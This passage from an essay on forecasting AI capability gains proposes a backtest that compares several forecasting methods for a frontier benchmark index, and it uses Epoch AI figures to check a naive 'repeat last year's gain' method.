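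The main difficulty is avoiding information from the future. Today's scores for 2023 models depend on benchmarks and results that came later. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could refit the index for each starting date using only results that were public by then. The outcome should be the gain measured within a single later edition of the index. The researcher should also use only the estimates of compute growth available at each starting date, which will be difficult for closed models whose developers disclosed nothing.

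At least four methods should compete:

- a straight line through all the frontier scores so far
- the previous twelve months' gain, repeated
- the three-case mixture with equal weights, using the compute growth estimated at each date
- the same mixture with a 10% reserve

The forecaster should fix the rules for each method before running any of them, and then score both the central forecasts and the ranges. About 80% of outcomes should fall within the 80% ranges, but with so few separate years, only a large departure from that figure would be informative. The logarithmic score would show whether the reserve was worth having. The forecaster should also update each method's forecast after six months and check whether the updates reduced the error.

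Epoch AI's September table allows a rough test of one competing method, which predicts that each year's gain will equal the previous year's. For the year to July 2025, it would have predicted a gain of 3.8 points, and the frontier gained 17.5. For the year to July 2026, it would have predicted 17.5 points, and the frontier gained 15.0. Two forecasts are too few to rank the method, but the errors of 13.7 and 2.5 points show how much a backtest's result will depend on late 2024.

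Researchers now know that reasoning models arrived in that period, and this could influence which methods they test. They should report results with and without that period. They should also record new forecasts, since no backtest can fully remove hindsight.

The backtest can assess the ranges, the reserve and the six-month updates, but it can barely test the split between 15, 10.8 and 7.5 points. Until growth in all research compute, not just in final training runs, slows sharply, the three cases will have to rest on evidence about how algorithms improve.
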